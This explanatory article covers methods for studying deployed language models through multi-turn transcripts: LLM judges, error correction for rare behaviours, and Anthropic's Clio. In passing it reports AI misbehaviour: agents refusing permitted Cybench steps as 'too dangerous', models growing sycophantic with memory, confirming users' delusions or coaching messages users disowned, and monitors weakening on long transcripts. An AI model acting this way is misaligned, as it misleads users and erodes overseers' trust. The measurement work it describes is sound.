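# Studying deployed language models through multi-turn transcripts: methods and limits

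## Transcripts, turns and recurring patterns

Transcript analysis is the study of a language model's behaviour through records of its conversations. Companies that run chatbots analyse their own logs, academics use chats that users have donated or made public, and government testers use records of their experiments. These analysts can find a false statement or a refusal in a single reply, but they need to read more of the conversation to see that the model flatters the user more as the chat goes on, keeps responding in the same way, or loses track of the task.

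Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, described a mild example. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message by asking permission to continue when it could have taken the obvious next step. It asked the same opt-in question for eight consecutive turns, and after one of them the user replied that they did not want it to continue. OpenAI found the conversation while searching its logs for chats in which the user's mood worsened. It rated the behaviour a borderline breach of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which advises against redundant text. Each question would be harmless on its own, so a test that scores single replies would have passed all eight.

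### The basic terms

A transcript is the stored record of a conversation: the user's messages, the model's replies and, if saved, the tool calls and written reasoning. It is usually part of a larger log. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, uses "log" for any record that a system generates in use, including timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

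A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Turns are easy to count in a chatbot conversation. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in a loop and decides which tools to call, can do a great deal within one turn, so repetition may also occur within a turn. For example, Dubois and colleagues list an agent repeatedly calling the same failed tool as something to look for.

A prefix is a conversation up to and including a chosen user message. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut real ChatGPT conversations into prefixes and had a newer model write the next reply. An eight-turn conversation contains eight prefixes, and the choice of prefix matters a good deal. If the opt-in conversation stops at the first user message, the new model has no earlier turns as context, but if it stops at the eighth,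 the context includes most of the earlier run of questions.

Users interact with the deployed system, which is the model together with its system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), filters, memory and tools. A researcher who sends prompts to the model alone is testing a slightly different system, and the difference can be enough to create or remove a recurring pattern, as a case below shows.

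A recurring pattern is a feature of the model's replies that returns across turns or conversations more often than a stated baseline. For example, suppose a model ends 30% of its replies with an offer to continue, and each reply is independent of the last. Eight offers in a row would then occur in about one of every 15,000 sets of eight replies, so finding such a run suggests that something in the conversation is sustaining it. If the model ends 95% of its replies that way, the same run occurs about two times in three, and the model's usual habit is enough to explain it.

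### How a model meets its own earlier words

A chat model generally retains nothing between turns. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier user messages and model replies with the new message at the end, and the model writes its next reply from all of that text. Newer interfaces resend the history automatically, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input. The text also has a maximum size, called the context window. Once a conversation exceeds it, the system has to cut or compress the older parts.

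OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another developer guide, describes conversations in which messages and replies carry over from step to step but the model's written reasoning does not, though some models can now keep it. So at the eighth turn, a model's context typically contains its seven earlier replies and little or none of the reasoning behind them.

A model's earlier replies in a conversation serve as examples of how to answer. A language model continues the text it receives, so if the assistant has ended seven messages with the same question, it is more likely to end the eighth that way too. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models rely too heavily on their earlier replies, so errors and quirks of style carry over from turn to turn.

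*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looks for this by marking a behaviour as present or absent at each turn, then comparing the probability that it appears after a turn that had it with the probability that it appears after a turn that did not. If the two are equal, the previous turn made no difference. The same comparison can be expressed as one number, the chance that a present behaviour stays present plus the chance that an absent one stays absent. With no carryover the sum is exactly 1, and anything higher means the behaviour tends to persist. In the invented example above, if an offer to continue raised the chance of another in the next turn from 30% to 90%, the sum would be 1.6, and the chance of a run of eight would rise from one in 15,000 to about one in seven.

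A sum above 1 can also come from differences between users rather than from the model copying itself. Some users invite a behaviour in every message and others never do, and pooling the two groups gives a sum above 1 even if the model's history has no effect on its replies. The cleaner test is to change the history and keep the user's messages the same.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on producing radio replies over a 36-turn dialogue. Each model saw either its own earlier replies or those from the real exchange. Under one heavily specified prompt, a model that had once answered with a bare acknowledgment became more likely to do so again. In one stretch it answered "Roger" three turns in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility, which it produced correctly when given the real history. When models saw their own replies, similarity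 to the real replies fell within the first ten turns and never recovered, but with the real history it stayed flat to the end.

This is very clear evidence of self-reinforcement, but the effect held only under that prompt. With lighter prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results, and pooled over all prompts, the true history brought no significant gain. So a model can reinforce its own habits, but whether it does seems to depend heavily on its instructions.

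### Four levels of recurrence

Dubois and colleagues classify the signals in a log by whether they appear in one message, in one transcript, or across a population of transcripts. Patterns in a population can recur across one person's conversations, across many users, or from one model version to the next, and studying each kind requires different data.

The repeated opt-in question is a pattern **within a conversation**. Seeing it requires only one complete transcript with the turns in order, so this is the most accessible level for outsiders. However, many conversations are too short to show such a pattern. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, point out that conversations in WildChat, a widely used public collection of real ChatGPT exchanges, average only 2.5 turns. Most chats that short end before an eight-turn run could develop.

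Across one person's conversations, a model can become more flattering because it knows more about the user. Jain and colleagues had 38 US students send their everyday queries to a study chatbot for two weeks, about 90 queries each on average. They then asked several models for personal advice, with and without context from those conversations. When the models received a memory profile summarizing the user, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. Neither did Llama 4 Scout, though it became more agreeable when it received the raw conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, found a similar pattern in a looser, qualitative comparison, where the wording became more deferential with memory switched on, across users of quite different backgrounds.

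Anonymous chats show none of this, so the researcher needs conversations linked to the same person, and preferably a copy of what the system remembered about them. Jain and colleagues collected this data by building their own website and paying people to use it.

**Across users.** OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. A single user who saw one "little goblin" in an answer would have little reason to suspect a pattern. The pattern became apparent only in aggregate data. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Those shares imply that goblins turned up nearly 80 times as often per response under that personality as elsewhere.

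To find this, a researcher needs a large sample from many users and a record of the settings each had chosen. Developers have both, but hardly anyone else does because, as OpenAI has acknowledged, user conversations are private and labs usually cannot share them with academics or independent researchers.

**Across model versions.** The same tic became more common after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This comparison applies the same measurement to logs from before and after the change. Sheahan reports that language models reading only conversation text could pick out differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already complained about or praised, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is some evidence that version differences show up in transcripts, although differences that are already known are easier to confirm.

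A before-and-after comparison also needs a list of everything else that changed. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking partway through its deployment because OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Someone comparing two snapshots could easily have attributed the drop to the model rather than to this change in the deployed system. Ordinary fluctuation is also a problem. Rates of the misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked often moved more within one deployment than between successive deployments, though system prompt updates confound that comparison too.

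### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records what users typed. It shows what they thought, or what they did after closing the window, only if they reported it there. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for cases where the assistant had led people into beliefs or actions that were not really their own. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases involving moral judgements, but they warned against reading much into that, because their method could detect such harm only when the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would have missed a person who regretted a decision a month later, or who told a friend about it and not the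 chatbot.

The system prompt and the memory are often missing too. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, replies can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may list some of these sources under a reply, but the list may be incomplete, and a shared link to the conversation omits it. Two people can therefore type identical messages and get different replies for reasons that appear in neither transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise anyone reading chatbot logs to establish the system prompt, the safety filters, the context window and whether users knew they were being recorded. An outsider with a file of donated chats will seldom have all of that. In a very long conversation, the transcript may also include early messages that the system had already cut from the context window by the time the model wrote its later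 replies.

OpenAI does not show its models' raw reasoning to developers who build on them, but offers a summary on request. In a sample response in its documentation, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a reader of the visible text would miss about 86% of what the model produced. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that detecting some kinds of misbehaviour relies on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Because OpenAI can read more of this reasoning than outsiders can, the two can have quite different evidence about the same conversation.

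### The methods for comparison

The case for studying long transcripts depends on what other methods of examining a model miss. One of these methods, the single-turn benchmark, collects one reply to each prompt in a fixed set and scores each reply separately. It is easy to run and repeat, and it reflects some of real use, since Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats make sense without the earlier conversation.

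In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave. This is useful for finding rare and serious failures that ordinary traffic may never reveal. OpenAI points out that a fault occurring once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. However, a successful attack is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the same fault.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. It requires access to those numbers, which a transcript alone does not give.

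A short-horizon evaluation is a safety test that ends after one reply or one brief session, so it can miss failures that appear only in longer conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time by identifying "subtle or evolving cues".

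## How a transcript becomes a measurement

To measure how often a model does something, researchers have to turn conversations into counts. Most logs are too large for people to read in full, so researchers usually prompt a language model, called a judge, to label most of the transcripts, and then people check how often its labels are wrong. Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: decide on the purpose, build a database, read some transcripts by hand, refine the question, design the judge, validate it and use the results.

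### The seven steps in one example

The example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The log analysis was meant to check whether anything in the runs made the scores invalid, before anyone took them as a measure of skill.

To build the database, the team dropped incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models, and standardised the records. They used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs to run automated checks over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some ready-made checks, including ones for refusals, signs that a model has recognised a test, and calls to unavailable tools.

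Scores were unexpectedly low, so the team read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. To estimate roughly how common this was, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed many others, because models varied their wording and some clear refusals used none of the obvious words. The wording differed most between model generations, which makes keyword counts especially unreliable for comparing versions. If a new model declines in new words, the count will fall even if the model refuses just as often.

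Reading the transcripts also helped the team narrow its question from whether the evaluation could be trusted to whether refusals were causing the failures, which is something a judge can look for. They defined four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent balks but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). The judge received whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In small trial runs, the judge sometimes continued working on the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the team rewrote the prompt to make its job clearer.

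To validate the judge, a researcher labelled transcripts by hand. On 400 samples, 99% of the four-way labels matched the judge's. In some of the mismatches, a model had given up on a puzzle by calling it unsolvable or blaming the software, so the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. Because the team revised the definition after looking at the validation set, and one person had supplied the labels, a fresh set would be a fairer test of the final judge.

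A team can then act on individual flags, for example by rerunning the attempts that ended in refusal, or use the labels as data to test whether some models or tasks produce more refusals than others.

### Choices in designing a judge

Whether researchers label single turns or whole conversations can change the result considerably. Suppose a model flatters the user in 2% of its replies, independently of everything else. About 10% of five-turn conversations will then contain some flattery, and about 55% of 40-turn conversations will. Labelling whole conversations would make long chats look much worse, even though the model is equally likely to flatter in every reply. Labelling each turn avoids this, but it misses problems that span several turns, such as the model contradicting itself or asking the same question eight times.

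The judge needs to see earlier turns to identify a repeat, but if it receives all of a long transcript, it may overlook material in the middle, a known weakness of language models. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long transcripts where the signal allows it, and asking the judge to cite the passage behind each label, because judges sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

If the judge gives a score rather than a yes or no, the researcher also has to choose a cutoff. A low cutoff catches more real cases but produces more false positives. That is sensible when people will read every flagged conversation, but not when the number of flags is the result. Judges' scores also tend to cluster at a few values, so a small change in the cutoff may reclassify no conversations or many at once.

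Finally, a judge can apply a fixed codebook, a written list of behaviours with definitions, or search without one. *Insights Generator* (2026), a study of automated search over agent logs, takes the open-ended approach. Its standard query covers any notable behaviour in the whole collection, and each finding must include its prevalence and cite at least three to five transcripts. This can reveal problems that nobody had listed, but the categories may not be stable. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, point out that when a language model invents the labels, shuffling the dataset changes them.

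A fixed codebook gives comparable counts, but only of what it lists. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for digital agents, gave its judge an "other" option for failures outside the codebook, and the judge used it in fewer than 0.5% of the runs it classified. The list may have been nearly complete, but the judge also had instructions to apply a code whenever a failure partly matched, which would keep "other" rare even with a poor list. It seems best to search the transcripts without a codebook first, then write one for counting.

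Soroka and colleagues also describe a way to find unfinished conversations without using a judge. They train a model on conversations that mostly end with the user's goal met, adding a marker at the end of each. The trained model then predicts what comes next in a new conversation. If it predicts the marker, the conversation counts as complete, and if it writes another turn, something is probably left to do. This method requires no human labels, but it depends on most users meeting their goals, so a failure that affected most conversations would look normal.

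### Precision, recall and agreement

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean cases that the judge does not flag, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate.

A judge model's recall means little without its specificity. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk, produced 100 runs known to be correct, and made 300 faulty ones by inserting a single fault in each. A small judge model with 8 billion parameters flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs, so its specificity was zero.

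Raw agreement between two labellers has a similar weakness, because two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labelers would agree if each kept their overall rate of "yes" but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

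*AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether agents follow procedures, used an automatic check and a language-model judge to assess whether tool records supported an agent's answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, mostly because both usually found the answers unsupported. The check found support in 20.9% of runs and the judge in 6.4%. Random labels at those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time, so agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09.

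Judges can do far better than this, even on labels that require comparing turns. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations labelled for changes in tone, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.89 with the majority of human annotators on whether the tone had drifted, and 0.93 on the direction of the drift.

### Counting a rare behaviour

Even a good judge can give a badly wrong rate when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain some behaviour, and a judge has 80% recall and 99.5% specificity. In 100,000 conversations the result is:

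| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | about 500 | about 580 |
| Not flagged | 20 | about 99,400 | about 99,420 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 580 conversations the judge flags, 80 are true positives, so its precision is about 14%. The raw rate is 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate of about 0.1%. The judge classifies about 99.5% of conversations correctly, which is less than the roughly 99.9% it would get right by never flagging anything.

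If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges. The observed rate is the sum of real cases caught and clean cases flagged by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

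true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.005795 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000795 / 0.795 = 0.001, which matches the true rate of 0.1%.

In practice nobody knows the judge's exact specificity. A researcher might label 1,000 clean conversations by hand and find that the judge flagged five, which gives an estimate of 99.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected prevalence is about 0.5% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end, where false positives alone would outnumber the observed flags. So even with 1,000 labelled conversations, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to five times the true prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing an interval that includes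 this uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If recall is 40% and specificity is 70%, the denominator is only 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

For a behaviour this rare, it is often better to have people read all 580 flagged conversations, which removes the false positives and leaves 80 confirmed cases. The misses are much harder to count because they make up about one in 5,000 of the unflagged conversations, so a reader could go through thousands without finding any. The confirmed count is therefore a reliable minimum, but calculating the full prevalence still requires an estimate of recall.

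### When the errors depend on the conversation

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all conversations, which is the more serious problem for studies of long ones. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of clean short conversations and 2% of clean long ones, and one conversation in six is long. The average false-positive rate is still 0.5%, and the correction still gives 0.1% overall. But if the researcher applies the correction to each group separately using the average error rates, the estimate for long conversations is about 2%, twenty times the true rate, and the estimate for short ones is below zero. The behaviour would wrongly appear to develop over a conversation because the judge makes more false positives on long conversations.

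A scorer's errors can also distort comparisons between prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then followed up either neutrally or with pressure. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, was a respectable 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds of prompt. These rates are rough because each prompt had only 48 replies, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates.

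A larger check on 300 matched cases is more convincing. Under the scorer's labels, follow-ups expressing certainty in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over neutral ones. A separate judge relabelled the same replies and put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Crayton also tried the correction on another pair of prompts, using error rates estimated separately for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to be useful. The reference labels also came from a language model, so these results show that the judges' disagreement varies between prompts, but it is less clear which judge is right. Even so, anyone comparing short with long conversations should label samples of both by hand.

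### The ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the quality checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns. The agent searches a menu, edits a cart, applies dietary limits and places the order once the customer confirms. The version tested serves a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. Although the agent was in production, the conversations came from a program rather than customers. The program generated them from 34 types of scenario, with five to nine user turns each.

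A judge marked every conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could also note a suspected bug. A separate automated gate determined the overall verdict. An analyst established the ground truth by reading every turn and tool call and recording only patterns that recurred across conversations.

In one batch, the human review found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had captured two (22%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the review confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had not failed any of the conversations. A later batch produced 85 confirmed issues out of 147 suspected, and 14 further patterns. With all batches pooled, the system captured roughly 18% of the patterns.

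Zhang and colleagues report that recall falls as a problem spreads over more of the conversation:

| Problem | What it takes to see it | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Invented price | One turn, checked against the cart | Low |
| Items in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
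| Agent stays in escalation after the user says "nevermind" | The whole session | About none |
| Agent loses track of which order the user is confirming | The whole session | About none |

In one scenario behind the last row, a user asks the price of a flat white, then how much caffeine it has, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally tells the agent to confirm the order. A reader has to go back three turns to tell whether the agent confirmed the right thing. The pattern is plausible, but the grades in the table are rough descriptions of example problems, not measured rates.

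The gate never used the judge's scores, which explains the 0% result more simply than an inability to detect problems in long conversations. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. It passed all 220 conversations in one set, although the judge had written bug notes on 125 of them. In 114 of those 125, the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no heading for such problems, so it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

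The headline recall therefore measures the whole pipeline, and the judge itself may have detected many more defects. How many more is unclear, because nobody checked whether the 125 notes were right. Some were probably false alarms. Two annotators independently read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge had written notes on 57%. The annotators agreed on 90% of the sample, but chance agreement was 74%, so kappa was only 0.61. Most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so the human ground truth probably undercounts defects too.

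I would not apply the percentages to any other system. They come from one product, one judge and one set of headings, and the program that generated the conversations favoured scenarios in which cross-turn problems are common. A single analyst supplied the ground truth for the batch with the 0% result. The failure in the codebook seems much more general. Half of the 30 patterns that people eventually confirmed had no matching heading, and any team with a short list of headings could have the same gap. The correction formula can't fix this, because when nothing is flagged, the observed rate is zero and the formula returns zero or less however many defects there are.

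### Stronger models and redesigned judges

Judges had more mixed results in other tests from 2026, and their performance depended heavily on how the researcher set them up. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Some of the inserted faults, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, left that reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

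Showing the judge every step and asking it to check each one both helped. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on correct ones. When it had to check each step, the gap was 100 points. But the step-by-step judge caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. It also did less well on faults that arose naturally. When a model ran the support desk itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and the judge flagged six.

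Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found a similar gain on longer records. They used 148 agent transcripts in which people had marked 841 errors. When GPT-5.4 read each transcript whole and named the steps containing errors, 29% of the steps it named on research tasks matched a human mark, compared with 7% on the longer coding tasks. The same model reached 82% on the research tasks and 86% on the coding tasks inside a system that judged each step separately and added some scores for the whole run. These figures measure the precision of the locations, not how many errors the system missed. Deepchecks produced the study and was testing its own framework. Madvil and colleagues also found inconsistencies in the human labels, with the same malformed tool call marked at different steps.

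Their step-by-step scores can miss recurring patterns. In one transcript that they analyse in detail, these scores missed the agent's failure to adapt after repeated errors, and only a score for the whole run reflected it. Scoring a conversation in pieces would also miss the repetition in ChatGPT's eight opt-in questions. One solution is to have the judge label every turn for a simple feature, such as whether it ends in an offer to continue, and have a program count how many turns in a row have that feature.

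Using a stronger model as the judge can also help. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of multi-turn conversations, one of which contained a single planted flaw, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction. To score, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished nearly 1,200 rating points above the weakest, which means its odds of judging the same pair correctly were roughly a thousand times better. The weaker judges tended to label every flaw as evasion.

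Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts failed to close the gap. Tang and colleagues also found that a judge does better on a test it wrote. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated and seventh on those generated by Opus 4.7. All these models are now several versions old, so the ranking is less interesting than the size of the differences.

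Some judges perform worse on longer transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as safety monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. With the most helpful combination of evidence and instructions, five held steady or improved as the transcripts grew. The other two lost up to 39 percentage points and ended barely above chance, a drop that could not be predicted from their results on short transcripts. A researcher who validates a judge only on short transcripts therefore knows little about how well it will perform on long ones.

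## Logs held by the developer

The company that runs a chatbot holds the most complete record of its use, often including the model version, the account and any rating the user left. It also has good reasons not to let staff read that record freely, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations and report only general patterns.

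### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. Clio first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation in a sample. A program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user asked the assistant to do, in a sentence or two.

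Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these embeddings to sort the conversations into groups, of which there can be thousands. It places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

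Next, a larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and short description for it. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse as a map or a tree. In one example from WildChat, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the conversation in a cluster about developing language models. That cluster was part of a broader one about machine learning, which was in turn part of a top-level cluster about explaining concepts and solving problems "across diverse fields". A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

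The patterns Clio can find depend on the question asked in the first step. If the question is about topics, Clio will group two conversations about divorce together even if the model flattered one user and challenged the other. A researcher looking for a recurring pattern in the model's replies therefore has to ask about the replies.

### Tests of its accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the clusters reflect the data by generating 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without the topic labels, then matched each cluster to the best-fitting topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Some of the gap may come from the test data, because Claude wrote the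 conversations and tended to be evasive about harmful subjects.

This is good evidence that Clio can count topics. It is weaker evidence that Clio can find habits in the model's behaviour, because the test did not include any. Real conversations are also messier. When reviewers compared 200 of them with Clio's summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

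### What the privacy filters remove

Clio has four privacy filters. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that names the clusters must also leave out private details, and a last model removes any cluster whose description still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

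The filters also remove much of what a transcript researcher would want. An analyst may learn that a model often agrees with users too readily, but will see at most a few example phrases. The analyst will not see which message prompted the agreement or how the wording changed between turn 5 and turn 50.

Clio's minimum cluster size also hides rare behaviour. If the minimum is 50 conversations and a behaviour occurs in one conversation out of every 50,000, a sample of a million would contain about 20 cases, which Clio would either discard or absorb into a larger cluster with a vaguer name. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

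Anthropic's own safety staff work with fewer restrictions, so they can see patterns in the logs that the company's published studies would have to leave out. They run Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final audit, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results back to accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a spam operation, which Anthropic banned. Staff also used Clio to find systematic errors in their safety classifiers, which often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and missed translations of sexually explicit text.

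Despite this loss of detail, the filters do not guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) added specially written chats to a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic patient chats they targeted. A privacy audit Anthropic reported in August 2026 did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not cover this kind of attack.

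Stronger privacy guarantees can remove even more detail. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing any one record barely change the probability of any published result. One way to do this is to add random noise to each category's count and publish only the categories that still pass a threshold, so rare ones tend to drop out. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research, recovers some of them by having a model use its general knowledge to suggest categories that are probably missing. It also releases an artificial table that preserves relations between attributes, which Clio's clusters do not show directly. The method answered questions about WildChat more accurately than earlier private methods, but long sequences of topic changes were still difficult, so the order of events in a conversation seems especially hard to preserve.

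### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?*, the source of the earlier cases in which users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, used Clio to study behaviour rather than topics. It covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, which they call disempowerment. They defined three kinds of potential for it:

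| Potential for | What it means | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the model | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life |

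A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the model as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was much more common, appearing in about one in 300.

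The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate ratings and all three kinds of potential.

In the same study, most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential seemed to escalate: the user voiced a suspicion, the model confirmed it, and the user came back with a bigger one. Conversations of the other two kinds were mostly stable, with users returning for one verdict or script after another. These findings bear directly on drift, but the study measured escalation very indirectly. Clio condensed 7,200 conversations with reality distortion potential into 132 cluster descriptions. A model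 then labelled the trajectory in each description, rather than in each conversation, and the label counted for every conversation in the cluster, about 55 on average.

### How well the judge did

The researchers validated the judge on a small sample of 50 English conversations, which one person rated on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The sample deliberately contained more severe cases than normal traffic. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe".

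In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screener also missed about 12% of those that the full judge rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

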